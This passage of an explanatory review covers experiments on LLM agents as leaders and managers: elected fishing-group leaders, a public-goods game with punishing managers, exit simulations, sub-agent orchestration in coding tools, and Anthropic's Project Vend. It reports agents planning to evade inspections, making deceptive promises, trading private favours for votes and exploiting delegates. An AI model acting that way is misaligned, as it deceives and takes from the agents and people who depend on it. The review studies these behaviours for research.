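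Groups with a fixed prosocial leader caught more fish than groups with elections in seven of the eight combinations of model, group size and honesty instruction, and survived longer in all eight. But if the fixed leader's character is unknown and each of the four types is equally likely, the expected result is a catch of about 150 tons and survival of about 3.6 months, well below the result with elections. Elections therefore mainly protect against a bad leader. Someone who could reliably identify a prosocial agent would do better to appoint it.

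The comparison isn't quite even, though. In a group of eight with elections, half of the members had assigned characters, and those who lost the election kept fishing. A group with a fixed leader had seven members with no assigned character. Elected leaders often faced competitive rivals, which fixed prosocial leaders never did, so the table may understate how well elections can work.

### What the voters knew, and what the leader could do

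Prosocial and altruistic candidates usually won, while competitive ones often got no votes at all. Voters could easily identify selfish candidates because they tended to announce their intentions. One individualistic candidate promised in its agenda to "create divisions among the other fishermen". Another, which had permission to hide its reasoning, wrote that it would push for strict inspections and look for ways to evade them itself. The instructions required candidates to keep their score on the character scale private but didn't explain how to conceal their motives while campaigning.

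A company selling an AI manager would probably not make that mistake. If Nadia's agent stood for election on the compute cluster, it would presumably promise to run the most urgent jobs first, and that promise might be honest even though it also served the agent's interests. Individualistic candidates did get more support in some runs with Gemini 2.5 Flash, particularly when agents were allowed to deceive.

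The leader's agenda could guide the other agents, but the simulation gave the leader no way to impose the fines and reduced quotas that candidates promised for overfishing. In one set of GPT-4o groups whose agents were allowed to deceive, the candidates were one prosocial, two individualistic and one competitive agent. The competitive agent caught an average of 23.6 tons a month, nearly four times a sustainable share. These groups lasted 1.8 months, about as long as groups with no leader.

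Elected leaders also helped different models in different ways. Groups of twenty GPT-4.1 agents emptied the lake in the first month without a leader, but lasted 5.6 months with an elected one when the instructions asked for honesty. Gemini 2.5 Flash groups with the same instructions lasted 5.9 months even without a leader, but fished so cautiously that they caught only 114 tons, compared with 213 tons under elected leaders.

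The best character for a leader may depend on the job. Slumbers, Leibo and Janssen (2025), in *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Human Behavioural Experiments*, simulated a settlement on Mars in which five agents divide their time between personal projects and shared infrastructure. According to Faulkner and colleagues, less altruistic leaders were better at keeping the settlement alive, perhaps because they pushed the others harder to contribute.

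### Electing a manager that can punish and reward

Seyedin and colleagues' *Hierarchical Game* gives the manager powers beyond persuasion. Five agents play 20 rounds. In each round, every agent receives 20 tokens and decides how many to put into a shared pot, which the experimenters multiply by 1.6 and divide equally among the agents. Each token in the pot returns 0.32 to every agent. If everyone contributes everything, each agent ends the round with 32 tokens, compared with 20 if nobody contributes.

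The manager sees what each agent contributed, while the others see only the total. It can spend up to 10 tokens a round on punishment and another 10 on rewards. Each token it spends takes 3 from another agent or gives it 3. The spending comes out of the manager's own earnings for the round, which are:

20 − own contribution + 0.32 × total contributions − spending on punishment and rewards + salary

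The manager normally earns no salary, but in some versions it receives 5 tokens a round, and in others it has to pay 3.

An agent that contributes nothing instead of 20 tokens gains 13.6. Spending 5 tokens on punishment takes 15 from an agent, so the manager can cancel the gains of two free-riders in a round. The manager also has a selfish reason to punish, because if this leads an agent to contribute 20 tokens in the next round, the manager's share of the pot rises by 6.4, more than the 5 it spent.

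Elections take place every five rounds. The current manager defends its record, and the candidates give speeches and can send private offers to individual voters. The candidate with the most votes wins, and ties are broken at random. The manager may run again and vote for itself.

### How much of the improvement came from the manager

In groups made up entirely of Grok 3 agents, 16% of contribution decisions counted as cooperative when the agents had no manager and couldn't communicate. With a manager, 100% did. Seyedin and colleagues conclude that enforcement made Grok 3 cooperate when it would not do so by itself.

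Their other results suggest that most of the improvement came from communication, with the manager adding perhaps five points. Members of the groups with a manager could also message each other. In a separate experiment, Grok groups that could talk but had no manager cooperated 95% of the time and contributed an average of 19 tokens out of 20.

The manager's effect on Qwen Plus is less certain. The model never cooperated without communication or a manager, and it cooperated 62% of the time with communication alone. With a manager as well, it cooperated 56% to 76% of the time in one experiment, depending on how the manager was chosen. In another experiment, with elected managers, it cooperated 88.5% of the time when agents didn't know whether the other players were human, and 96.5% when their instructions described the others as human. Seyedin and colleagues still flagged 13% to 33% of Qwen's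 promises under a manager as deceptive, meaning that the agent's contribution differed substantially from the amount promised.

The manager's effect is clearer in mixed groups, each with five of the six models. Agents in these groups could talk to each other with or without a manager. With an elected manager, cooperation was 99% to 100% in every mix. Without one, it fell by 9 to 19.5 points in the five mixes that included Qwen, but by only half a point in the mix that didn't. When Qwen and Grok were both in a group without a manager, their contributions drifted towards zero by the last round. Four Claude agents could keep a single Qwen agent cooperating without a manager, so the manager's power mattered most where peer pressure had started to fail.

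All of these percentages count any positive contribution as cooperation, so an agent that puts in 1 token counts the same as one that puts in 20. In one test, Claude agents under a Qwen manager cooperated 100% of the time but contributed only 10 tokens each, which earned them half the possible gain. Under a Grok manager, they contributed 19.9 tokens each.

The results are also noisy. Seyedin and colleagues ran groups with no manager and no communication in two experiments. Gemini cooperated 96% of the time in one and 55.5% in the other, while DeepSeek cooperated 64% and 97% of the time, respectively. Each condition had at most five runs, so a gap of a few points between two kinds of manager is very little evidence of a real difference.

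### Good players and good managers

A model's conduct as a player didn't predict how well it would manage. Claude-run groups earned the most, and Grok-run groups came second under a fixed manager even though Grok usually contributed nothing when left alone. GPT-4o nearly always contributed something as a player but ranked fifth of six as a manager.

In those groups, the manager and the workers all ran on the same model, so it was hard to separate the manager's effect from the workers'. Seyedin and colleagues therefore put one model in charge of four agents running on another. Qwen workers cooperated 91% to 95% of the time whether their manager was Claude, Grok or GPT-4o, but they contributed 18 to 19 tokens under Claude or Grok and about 13 under GPT-4o.

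The results list no spending on punishment or rewards in any of these pairings. The threat of punishment may have been enough, or the manager may have helped mainly by saying what it expected. The advisory leads on the compute cluster also succeeded without taking away anyone's tools, so authority may work partly by giving agents one set of instructions to follow.

### What happens when the job pays

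A salary of 5 tokens a round gives an agent a direct financial reason to want the job and makes buying votes affordable. Over a five-round term, the manager earns 25 extra tokens. It could spend 12 tokens rewarding each of two voters, whose votes together with its own would make a majority, and still be one token ahead. Each voter would receive 36 tokens.

The next table shows how often agents made private offers of favours for votes, per 100 agent-rounds (one agent playing one round):

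| Model | No salary | Salary of 5 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 20.0 | 23.8 |
| Qwen Plus | 12.0 | 26.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0 | 7.2 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0 | 4.2 |
| Grok 3 | 0 | 1.4 |
| GPT-4o | 0 | 0 |

Claude and Qwen made deals even when the manager's job was unpaid, and adding a salary led three more models to do so. Of the deals the researchers could trace, only 18% were carried out. Voters broke 39% and managers broke 33%.

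It is less clear whether these deals are corrupt. In one example, Claude tells a voter that it will push for high contributions and reward agents that cooperate, then asks for the voter's support. A human candidate could say the same in a public speech. Seyedin and colleagues acknowledge that governance and corruption can be hard to tell apart here, and they haven't checked their automatic sorting of messages against human judgement. Even so, the rest of the group would find it harder to hold a manager to a private promise than to a public one, and a manager that owes its job to two voters has less reason to care about the other two.

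### Punishment without a name attached

In the Hierarchical Game, everyone normally sees whom the manager punished, how heavily, and why. In one variation, the punished agent lost tokens without an explanation, and nobody else saw the punishment. The agent could still guess that the manager was responsible, since only the manager can punish.

Under open punishment, none of the promises by Claude, GPT-4o or Grok counted as deceptive. Under anonymous punishment, the rates were 2.0% for Claude, 2.4% for GPT-4o and 4.3% for Grok. Qwen's rate hardly changed, from 21.4% under open punishment to 21.7% under anonymous.

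These increases are small and concern what agents said about their own contributions, so they don't show that managers became less honest when they could act in secret. One possible reason for the increases is that when punishment is public, the whole group can see which behaviour is punished. Secrecy also makes it harder for voters to judge the manager, since they can't tell whether it punishes free-riders or agents that voted against it.

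### Why the managers kept their jobs

In groups running on a single model, agents kept the manager in all 27 elections in which they could have replaced it. In groups that mixed models, they replaced the manager in 4 of 48 elections (8.3%), each time switching from Claude to Grok or from Grok to Claude.

The voting rule helps the current manager because the opposing votes in these elections were split among several candidates. A manager that votes for itself needs only one other supporter to win if the remaining three agents each vote for a different candidate. A run-off between the top two candidates, or a direct vote on whether to keep the manager, would remove that advantage.

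Low turnover among managers is not enough to establish Seyedin and colleagues' conclusion that elections barely worked. In the elections that worked best in Hamman, Weber and Woon's experiment with people, groups re-elected managers 93.3% of the time when those managers made everyone contribute fully. The mixed groups in the Hierarchical Game cooperated almost all the time, so their voters had little reason to replace a manager.

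All-Qwen groups had more reason to be dissatisfied, since their agents cooperated less often and kept making false promises. But every other candidate was also a copy of Qwen, so a new manager would probably have been no better. It would be a stronger sign of failure if voters kept a bad manager when a clearly better candidate was running.

### Why the two election studies rank fixed managers differently

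Faulkner and colleagues found that elected leaders outperformed fixed ones by 16.7% in total catch. Seyedin and colleagues ranked fixed managers above both elected and rotating managers. The studies differ mainly in what counts as a fixed manager.

In AgentElect, the average for fixed leaders includes leaders designed to be selfish, and a quarter of them are competitive agents under which the lake almost always collapses. Elections do well because they usually keep those agents from leading. In the Hierarchical Game's comparison, the manager and every possible replacement run on the same model, so an election can't produce a much better manager, but it can still give agents a reason to campaign and make deals.

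The gap in the Hierarchical Game is also very small. Averaged over the six models, agents gained about 302 tokens under fixed managers, 299 under rotating ones and 295 under elected ones. Gains were only about 2% higher under fixed managers than under elected ones, and rotation came second on this measure, not last. Each agent would gain only 240 tokens even if all agents contributed fully in every round, so the totals seem to include something besides the shared pot.

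The studies agree more than their rankings suggest, because AgentElect's fixed leader, when prosocial, usually does better than elected leaders, as do the fixed managers in the Hierarchical Game. Elections are most useful when candidates differ and voters can tell which ones are good. On the compute night, an organisation that has already tested a neutral coordinator would gain little from an election. An election would help much more if four researchers had to choose among one another's agents and each agent's record showed how it treats other people's jobs.

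The prospect of losing the next election can also make a manager behave better. Neither study isolates this effect. In AgentElect, the researchers fixed the leaders' characters in advance, and in the Hierarchical Game, replacement almost never happened, so the threat of it was weak. A direct test would compare the same manager, with the same powers, with and without an upcoming election.

The manager would also need the opportunity to take something valuable. The leader in AgentElect can overfish, but so can every other agent. The manager in the Hierarchical Game can destroy another agent's tokens but can't keep them, and leaving aside any salary, it loses money by using its powers. The mediators in CoopEval have no interests of their own. Voters in these experiments could therefore choose a careless or ineffective manager, but no manager could use its office to take what belonged to the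 voters.

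## Simulations in which agents can leave their manager

Mukhopadhyay and colleagues tested managers that could take what belonged to their delegates. The delegates could leave, join another manager or become managers themselves. The researchers ran ten simulations, each with 30 agents running on OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna. The payoffs are those of the worked example in the section on exit. Each group has a shared cost of 1 a round, each delegate loses 0.6, and the manager gains 0.4 a round from each delegate it exploits. In that example, group sizes of 3 to 7 were viable.

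The ten runs formed five pairs, and both runs in a pair used the same random draws. In one run of each pair, a randomly chosen agent began as the manager of everyone else. In the other, all 30 agents began independent, one volunteer became the first manager, and the rest chose whether to join it.

### One period of the game

Each run lasted 20 periods, and each period started with five rounds in which nobody could leave. In any of these rounds the manager could begin exploiting one or more delegates, and it then kept taking 0.4 from each of them until the period ended. An exploited delegate noticed immediately, but the others didn't see it. The prompts used the term "alternative treatment" instead of "exploitation".

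After the fifth round, the groups change in a fixed order:

1. Every exploited delegate has to leave its manager.
2. Each manager decides whether to continue. If it stops, its remaining delegates become free.
3. The remaining delegates of the other managers decide whether to stay.
4. Free agents can volunteer to manage. If several do, the simulation picks one at random, so at most one new manager appears each period.
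5. The other free agents each choose a manager or work alone.

An agent that has left a manager can't go straight back. A coin toss before each of its later choices determines whether the old manager becomes available again. Agents see which managers they can join but don't know about the coin toss. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues added the coin toss because permanent bans would gradually use up the choices in a fixed population of 30, whereas real organisations keep meeting new people.

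### Groups that formed but did not last

Two or more groups of 3 to 7 members coexisted in 117 of the 200 periods, including at least one period in every run. The maximum possible was 190, because every run had only one manager in its first period.

| | Started under one manager | Started independent |
|---|---|---|
| Periods with at least two groups of 3 to 7 | 55 of 100 | 62 of 100 |
| Share of agents' time spent in groups of 3 to 7 | 24.6% | 29.2% |
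| Share of delegates' time spent being exploited, after period 1 | 52.9% | 42.2% |
| Managers' share of the gains from delegation | 104.4% | 91.9% |
| Delegates' share | −4.4% | 8.1% |

No run became stable. One kept at least two groups of the right size (3 to 7 members) for ten periods in a row, but in other runs groups grew to as many as 14 members and then broke up. On average, only seven to nine of the 30 agents were in a group of the right size at any time. Even those agents weren't necessarily well treated, since the count is based only on group size, not on what the manager did.

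The payoffs give agents a reason to change groups. *Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks* (2026) calls a division into groups *Nash-stable* if no agent would rather be in another group. If all managers were honest, no division into several groups would be Nash-stable, because a delegate could always save money by moving to a group at least as large as its own.

### How managers can take more than all of the gains

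The percentages compare each agent's payoff with what it would get by working alone. An agent working alone loses 1 a round. In a group of five, each member loses only 0.2, but the four delegates each lose another 0.6 by giving up control. Together, the five are 1.6 a round better off than if they had worked alone.

If the manager exploits nobody, it gains 0.8 and each delegate gains 0.2, so the manager gets half of the total gain. If it exploits all four delegates, it gains 2.4 and each delegate loses 0.2. The manager's share is then 150%, and the delegates' combined share is −50%. When the manager's share is above 100%, the delegates as a group would have done better by never delegating. This happened in four of the five runs that started under one manager. In all five runs that started with independent agents, the delegates gained overall.

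More generally, if a group has *m* members and the manager exploits a fraction *x* of its delegates, the manager's share of the gain is:

2.5/m + x

The first term does not depend on exploitation. Even an honest manager of a group of three gets 83% of the gain, because it keeps control of its own decisions and so avoids the loss of 0.6. Judging by the exploitation rates in the table, only about half of the managers' share came from exploitation. The rest follows from the payoffs that Mukhopadhyay and colleagues chose, and it would shrink if delegates lost less by giving up control.

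The same arithmetic helps explain why agents kept joining. A delegate that can't predict whom the manager will exploit breaks even when *x* is 1 − 2.5/m, which is 50% in a group of five and 75% in a group of ten. So joining a large group could make sense even if its manager exploited more than half of the delegates.

### Two models in the same situations

Mukhopadhyay and colleagues also asked GPT-6 Sol, a larger model, to make the same decisions as Luna in these runs, with the same instructions, history and options. Sol didn't see Luna's answers, and its own answers had no effect on the runs. Luna volunteered to manage in 96.5% of 4,551 decisions and Sol in 99.2%.

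They differed more in what they did with the job. In 1,988 decisions, a manager could begin exploiting at least one more delegate. The next table shows how often each model did so:

| | Luna | Sol |
|---|---|---|
| All decisions | 31.8% | 41.8% |
| Runs that started under one manager | 36.4% | 38.6% |
| Runs that started with independent agents | 28.1% | 44.3% |
| Groups of 3 to 7 | 20.8% | 31.5% |
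| Groups of more than 7 | 28.0% | 44.0% |

Both models exploited more in groups above the theoretical limit, but they also exploited many delegates in groups below it. Luna's overall rate is higher than its rate in either size range because of groups of two, where both models selected nearly every delegate they could. In theory, a manager has the most to lose in these groups, since its own cost doubles if its only delegate leaves. But the theory assumes that delegates who are treated well will stay. The delegate in a group of two would be better off alone, so the manager may expect it to leave anyway.

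Luna chose exploitation in fewer situations than Sol, but it wasn't simply a milder version of Sol. In 440 situations only Sol chose exploitation, and in about 240 only Luna did. When Luna began exploiting, it also targeted more of the available delegates, 82% compared with Sol's 74%.

Mukhopadhyay and colleagues used software to sort the words in the models' written explanations into four themes. In the 440 situations where only Sol exploited, the higher costs that follow when delegates leave had 67% of the weight in Luna's explanations and 3% in Sol's. Turnover, meaning that other agents would soon replace those who left, had 65% of the weight in Sol's explanations and 15% in Luna's.

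The theme of higher costs doesn't explain much by itself, because Luna also wrote far more than Sol about it when neither model exploited. Emphasis on turnover matches the decisions more closely. Sol gave turnover about 50 points more weight than Luna when only Sol exploited, but only 15 points more when neither did. However, a model's written explanation may not be the cause of its decision.

Sol may also have been right. According to the replacement calculation in the section on exit, the threat of leaving can't protect any group worth joining if managers fill more than about 37% of vacancies each period. The study doesn't report how quickly managers filled vacancies, but depleted groups often recovered. If managers filled them faster than that rate, Sol's higher rate of exploitation could reflect a better calculation of what its instructions rewarded, not a greater willingness to exploit.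 But Sol often began exploiting new delegates in rounds two to four, which counts against this explanation because starting in the first round brings in the most.

### If leaving were voluntary

The rules forced every exploited delegate to leave, so the departures don't show whether AI agents would recognise a bad manager and leave by choice. The rules also caused much of the instability. When managers exploit about half of their delegates, the rules end about half of all relationships every period. If leaving had been voluntary, groups might have been larger and lasted longer, with exploited delegates still in them.

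This rule is less likely to explain the exploitation itself, because managers exploited delegates even though every victim was certain to leave. If some victims chose to stay, managers would lose less by exploiting delegates.

*Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (Chen, 2026) gives some idea of how agents would choose whether to leave. Chen placed agents in small groups with arbitrary names, had them share points for ten rounds, and then added scripted events. In one, two members of an agent's own group targeted it for five rounds while the other members went along. When agents could give up 3 of their 10 points to change groups, 92% to 100% of the targeted agents did so on 14 of the 15 models tested. On 13 models, no agent gave up points to leave if nothing bad had happened.

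The same agents showed little interest in moving just to be better off. Chen made 2,304 free offers to change groups when some groups were much richer than others. Agents running on eight models accepted none of these offers, and those on six more accepted at most 10%. They usually explained that their own group had treated them well. An honest manager with a better offer might therefore struggle to attract agents until their current manager had mistreated them.

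These groups had no manager, and open persecution is easier to notice than a small loss each round. The direct test would be to rerun Mukhopadhyay and colleagues' simulations, changing only that exploited delegates can decide whether to stay.

### The coin toss and the supply of new delegates

The hidden coin toss weakens the punishment for exploitation. After an agent has chosen a manager two more times, there is a 75% chance that its old manager is available to it again. A manager that drives out six delegates may therefore get some of them back. This rule partly shaped Sol's reasoning about turnover, even though Sol didn't know it existed.

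The rate of exploitation therefore depends on how fast newcomers are assumed to arrive. The finding that several groups can form depends less on this assumption, because agents could join new managers without waiting for a coin toss. Researchers could test how much the assumption matters by running the game with permanent bans, with no bans, and with a steady flow of agents that have no history. Recording how long each vacancy lasted would also show whether Luna or Sol had the better forecast.

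Chen found that managers might also fill vacancies by inviting agents from other groups. When the richest other group invited them, 93% of GPT-4o agents and all GPT-4o-mini agents moved, but at most 3% of agents on six stronger models did. Invitations could therefore work well on weaker agents, even when they come from managers those agents ought to avoid.

### Instructions to look after oneself

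Every agent was instructed to maximise its own payoff and told that all the others were doing the same. This is reasonable for studying self-interested managers, and it doesn't undermine the conclusion that agents' ability to leave restrains such managers only weakly. But 42% and 53% are not estimates of how often an ordinary AI manager would exploit its users.

*LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (Erlei and Meub, 2026) suggests that removing the instruction might not change much. It simulates a market in which four experts compete for four customers, all running on GPT-5.1. A customer has either a small or a big problem, and only the expert can tell which. The cheap treatment costs the expert 2 and fixes only small problems, while the expensive one costs 6 and fixes both. A customer that picks an expert has to accept the treatment and the bill, much like a delegate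 during a locked-in period. In each of 16 rounds, the customer can choose a different expert or stay out of the market.

Experts told to maximise their own profit tried to cheat, and so did experts with no stated objective. Experts told to care about fairness or about everyone's total benefit rarely cheated, though those told to be fair often sold treatment that customers didn't need. Because customers could go elsewhere and chose mainly by price, competition pushed prices down, but it didn't make the experts more honest.

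Wording could also affect the results. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) simulated a fishery where agents vote on their own laws, and found that one sentence of framing could change the rate at which agents removed themselves from 2.5% to 91%. The phrase "alternative treatment" presents exploitation as a technical option, and the prompt asks the manager to calculate its gain. A useful variant would describe the same payoffs as taking from a delegate. Another would instruct only the managers to serve their delegates and leave the delegates self-interested. The gap between Luna and Sol should be tested in the same ways, because it may exist only under instructions to maximise.

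### Warnings and complaints

Agents in these simulations could not talk to one another. If a manager exploited Omar's agent, Rosa's agent could join the same manager in the next period without knowing about it. Agents had instructions to treat a lack of experience with a manager as "uncertainty, not evidence about its policy". An exploited delegate also couldn't complain and offer to stay if the manager stopped, which is the main use of voice in the models of exit.

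The results therefore show how exit works when it is the only check on a manager. They don't show that delegates who can share information would fare as badly. Other experiments give mixed evidence on whether such information helps. When Erlei and Meub let customers recognise experts they had used before, the effects on honesty were small and inconsistent. Those customers were relying on their own experience, but the models in Tewolde and colleagues' games also made poor use of public records.

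Chen's agents reacted more strongly to what they saw happen to others. An agent that only watched a member of its group being persecuted reported a drop in attachment to the group about half as large as the victim's. If delegates could see each other's treatment, some of those not yet exploited might also leave, and exploitation would then do the manager much more harm. However, an agent that reports weaker attachment on a questionnaire won't necessarily leave.

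Voice also helped after the damage was done. Chen compared an apology from the persecutors, the return of the points they had taken, and a public reprimand by the rest of the group. On 14 of the 15 models, the reprimand restored the victim's attachment most. On the stronger models, victims still gave the persecutors almost nothing afterwards. By analogy, if a group could replace its manager, complaints might keep the group together without keeping the manager in its role.

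Publishing each manager's record of exploitation in the simulations would help here, as would letting agents send messages. Messages would be less reliable because a rival manager could spread false warnings. It would be best to test the two changes separately.

### What five pairs of runs can establish

The study's thousands of decisions come from only ten runs, and decisions within a run depend on one another. Some results are consistent enough that this matters little. Each of the ten runs produced several groups, and exploitation was common from both starting points.

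The effect of the starting point is less certain. Delegates did better in the runs that began with independent agents, and at least four of the five pairs fit this pattern. But even if all five do, chance alone would make all five pairs differ in the same direction about 6% of the time. The gap between 55 and 62 periods is even weaker evidence. The difference between Luna and Sol also varies, from 2 points in the runs that started under one manager to 16 in the others.

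More pairs would settle the effect of the starting point, and longer runs would show whether that effect fades. Comparing the models requires separate runs with Sol, which has so far only reacted to histories created by Luna's choices. A population of Sol managers might exploit so many delegates that agents stopped joining.

### Other experiments on leaving and switching

The simulations by Mukhopadhyay and colleagues appear to be the only ones so far in which AI agents move between self-interested managers, and few other experiments let agents switch anything.

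In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) repeated Gürerk's experiment with seven AI agents in place of people. Over 15 rounds, the agents chose between a community with sanctions and one without. Agents running on GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama-3.3-70B chose the community with sanctions at least 97% of the time, about as often as people did by the end of the original experiment. The reasoning model o1-mini chose it only 28% of the time and contributed 5 of its 20 tokens on average. The agents used rewards more than punishment, whereas people mostly punished.

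Joining the better institution, the one with sanctions, didn't guarantee good results. One version of o3-mini always chose it but contributed only about 11 tokens. Neither group had a manager. All these models are now out of date.

*Social Behavior Among Autonomous AI* (Fardnia, Seyedin and colleagues, 2026) describes simulations in which eight agents running on small, older models could keep or drop individual partners. Cooperative models gained connections, while groups of the less cooperative Gemma3 lost them. Agents cooperated more when instructed to maximise their own wealth than when given neutral instructions (89% compared with 65%), which is another reason to test the effect of such instructions instead of assuming it.

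Delegates could leave in all of Mukhopadhyay and colleagues' runs, so the runs measure only indirectly how much the right to leave restrained managers. If delegates could not leave, a manager that followed its instructions would exploit every one of them from the first round, because it would lose nothing by doing so. The observed exploitation rates of 42% to 53% suggest that the prospect of losing delegates prevented roughly half of the possible exploitation.

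That estimate assumes that managers would take everything if they could. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026) tested something similar with four agents sharing a pool that regrows. One agent, the "king", moved last and could take everything the others had left, and nobody could leave or replace it. Averaged over six models, groups of equals kept the pool going for all 12 rounds in 90% of runs, compared with 23% for groups with a king. The amount kings took varied widely by model, with GPT-4o taking about 30% of what remained each round and GPT-4o-mini taking 96%. Kings had a selfish reason to let the pool regrow, so their restraint doesn't directly show how managers would act when they lose nothing by taking 0.4 a round. Running the same managers with and without exit would show how much they actually take.

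## Managers in deployed systems and workplace benchmarks

Sub-agents in commercial products can't leave their manager. A *main agent* creates them for one task, and they stop running once they return the result. Developers use "delegation" to mean that the main agent assigns tasks to sub-agents, whereas agents in the models and simulations delegated decisions to a manager. In commercial products, the user hands over control by giving the main agent a job and letting it decide how to do it.

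### How a main agent runs its sub-agents

*MS-Eval* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the design shared by Claude Code, Codex and Cursor, three popular coding products. The main agent decides whether and how to split a task, and only the main agent has the tool that creates sub-agents. Each sub-agent gets its own instructions, a short list of permitted tools and a separate context window (the text a model can take into account at once). Several sub-agents can work at the same time, and each returns a brief summary so that the main agent doesn't have to read everything the sub-agent read. The drawback is that the main agent knows only what is in the summary unless it goes back to check.

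In *Towards self-driving codebases*, Lin describes a stricter version that Cursor built for very large projects. A planner writes tasks but no code, and it doesn't know which worker picks up each task. Each worker has its own copy of the code and can't message anyone while it works. When a worker finishes, it sends the planner one report covering what it did, any concerns, and any departures from the task. A planner with too much to handle can put a subplanner in charge of part of the project, and the subplanner can do the same.

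Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, keeps tighter control over which agents can change the code. *Multi-Agents* (Yan, 2026) reports that in the systems that have worked for the company, several agents contribute ideas but only one makes changes. In April 2026, Yan still saw little adoption of swarms in which many agents write code in parallel.

Office products range from ServiceNow's orchestrator, which coordinates specialised agents across departments, to simple routers. Reid and colleagues found that customer-facing systems often just pass a query, with its full context, to one specialist agent. Often only one agent is active at a time, so the router has little to manage.

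Companies also differ in when they require human approval. Anthropic's shop-running agent, described below, could research products and suppliers but had no way to pay, so a person had to approve every purchase. Cursor did not intervene during the week its system spent building a web browser. According to The Decoder's *Cursor's agent swarm suggests cheaper models can handle most coding*, a study from late 2025 found that 68% of agents in production took at most ten steps before a person stepped in.

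Requiring more human approvals doesn't necessarily give people more control. Reid and colleagues warn that people who face a stream of requests start to approve them by reflex. They suggest slipping known errors into the stream and counting how many the reviewers catch.

### Managing whole projects in MA-Gym

*Orchestrating Human-AI Teams* (Masters, Vellanki and colleagues, 2025) introduces MA-Gym, a simulator for testing AI agents as project managers. Its 20 workflows include a marketing campaign, a contract negotiation and a university accreditation. The manager can break up tasks, change their order, inspect results, send messages, and assign work to AI agents or simulated people. A simulated client can change its priorities during a workflow.

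Masters and colleagues tested three managers, all running on GPT-5. For the first, the simulator chose each type of action at random, and GPT-5 only filled in the details. The second reasoned about the state of the project before each action. The third assigned every task to a worker at the start and then left the team alone. Each manager ran every workflow five times, with these average scores out of 1:

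| Manager | Goals achieved | Constraints followed |
|---|---|---|
| Random actions | 0.135 | 0.432 |
| Reasons before each action | 0.313 | 0.589 |
| Assigns everything at the start | 0.502 | 0.475 |

Masters and colleagues found that the manager that assigned every task at the start and did not intervene afterward achieved the most, and they conclude that a manager's interventions can do harm. That manager was also faster than the step-by-step manager in 16 of the 20 workflows, and it saved 83 hours on the marketing campaign. The step-by-step manager took 46.9 hours on average, largely because later tasks had to wait for people to finish earlier ones.

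Part of the gap may come from the limit of 100 manager actions per run, which restricts a manager that works step by step far more than one that assigns everything at once.

The step-by-step manager was better at following rules, especially in work with many documents and audits. The constraint scores need careful interpretation, though, because a manager can apparently score close to 0.475 without completing any tasks, as the random manager did when it scored 0.432.

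MA-Gym compares three ways of managing a team, but it doesn't compare a managed team with a self-organising one. The third manager comes closest to self-organisation because its workers were on their own after the first step, though they still had a central plan. The managers had no stake of their own in the outcome. GPT-5 is now well behind the leading models, so the scores are weak evidence of what current managers can do.

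### Knowing when to use sub-agents

Ding and colleagues tested a narrower skill, deciding when to delegate work. They collected 166 tasks in areas such as course administration, online sales and stock-market analysis. They judged that 89 called for sub-agents and 77 did not, and they wrote an ideal division of work. The ideal plan for a presentation surveying research papers, for example, uses nine sub-agents in three waves.

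Eight models did the tasks twice, once alone and once with the option of creating specialised sub-agents. The last two columns of the table are ratios calculated from the published scores, where 1 means that performance or cost was the same as when the model worked alone. Both columns cover only tasks on which the model used sub-agents, and the cost column is further limited to tasks it solved.

| Main agent's model | Used sub-agents when not needed | Used none when needed | Success rate compared with working alone | Cost compared with working alone |
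|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 17% | 51% | 1.29 | 0.96 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 60% | 16% | 1.19 | 1.60 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 51% | 27% | 1.05 | 2.13 |
| GLM-5.3 | 65% | 9% | 1.03 | 1.47 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 57% | 17% | 1.02 | 2.02 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 30% | 39% | 0.85 | 1.93 |
| MiniMax-M3 | 9% | 80% | 0.75 | 1.66 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 94% | 8% | 0.74 | 2.65 |

GPT-5.6-Sol created sub-agents for almost everything. It solved fewer tasks than it did alone and cost more than twice as much per solved task. Kimi K3 was much more selective and was the only model whose success, speed and cost all improved with sub-agents. MiniMax-M3 used sub-agents even less than Kimi K3 but did badly, so being selective isn't enough. About 53% of the work Kimi K3 delegated matched the ideal plan, compared with 29% for MiniMax-M3.

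Ding and colleagues conclude that most open models benefit from sub-agents and that users of the two closed models, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol, should stick to a single agent. I'm cautious about the second conclusion because all eight models ran in Kimi-Code, a program from the company that makes Kimi K3. The closed models might manage sub-agents better in their own makers' software, Claude Code and Codex.

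The ideal plans are also open to question. When Ding and colleagues gave DeepSeek-V4-Flash the plans in advance, its delegation matched them 93% of the time. It took about 13% fewer steps than it did alone, but it solved no more tasks and cost more than three times as much. Their overall index still counts matching the plans in a model's favor, which puts Kimi K3 fourth even though it gained the most from its sub-agents.

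Having the option of sub-agents helped in 625 of the 1,328 pairs of runs and hurt in 703. In 559 of these pairs the main agent did the work by itself, so sub-agents can't explain the difference. In the remaining pairs, delegating helped in 320 and hurt in 449. It helped most often by keeping bulky material out of the main agent's context or by running parts of the task in parallel. In more than half of the cases where a model failed a task it had solved alone, a sub-agent's mistake carried through to the final result.

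### An AI chief executive for a shop

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a small office shop run by Claudius, an agent based on the company's Claude models. Anthropic set up the shop with Andon Labs, which tests AI agents. Claudius lost money at first, partly by giving discounts and free items to anyone who asked. The two companies therefore gave it a manager, an AI chief executive called Seymour Cash, which set sales targets and required Claudius to report to it and get its approval for financial decisions.

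Discounts fell by about 80%, and the number of items given away halved. But refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and these also cost the shop money. Cash refused more than 100 requests for lenient treatment of customers but approved about eight times as many. The two agents sometimes spent the night exchanging messages about "eternal transcendence".

The shop started to make money, but in the same period Claudius got newer models, a customer database, a display of what each item had cost, and a rule to research prices and delivery times before quoting them. The staff also got tired of haggling. Nobody can tell from the profits whether Cash helped, because there was no second shop with the same changes but no chief executive. Anthropic thinks the procedures made a large difference and that Cash may even have been a hindrance.

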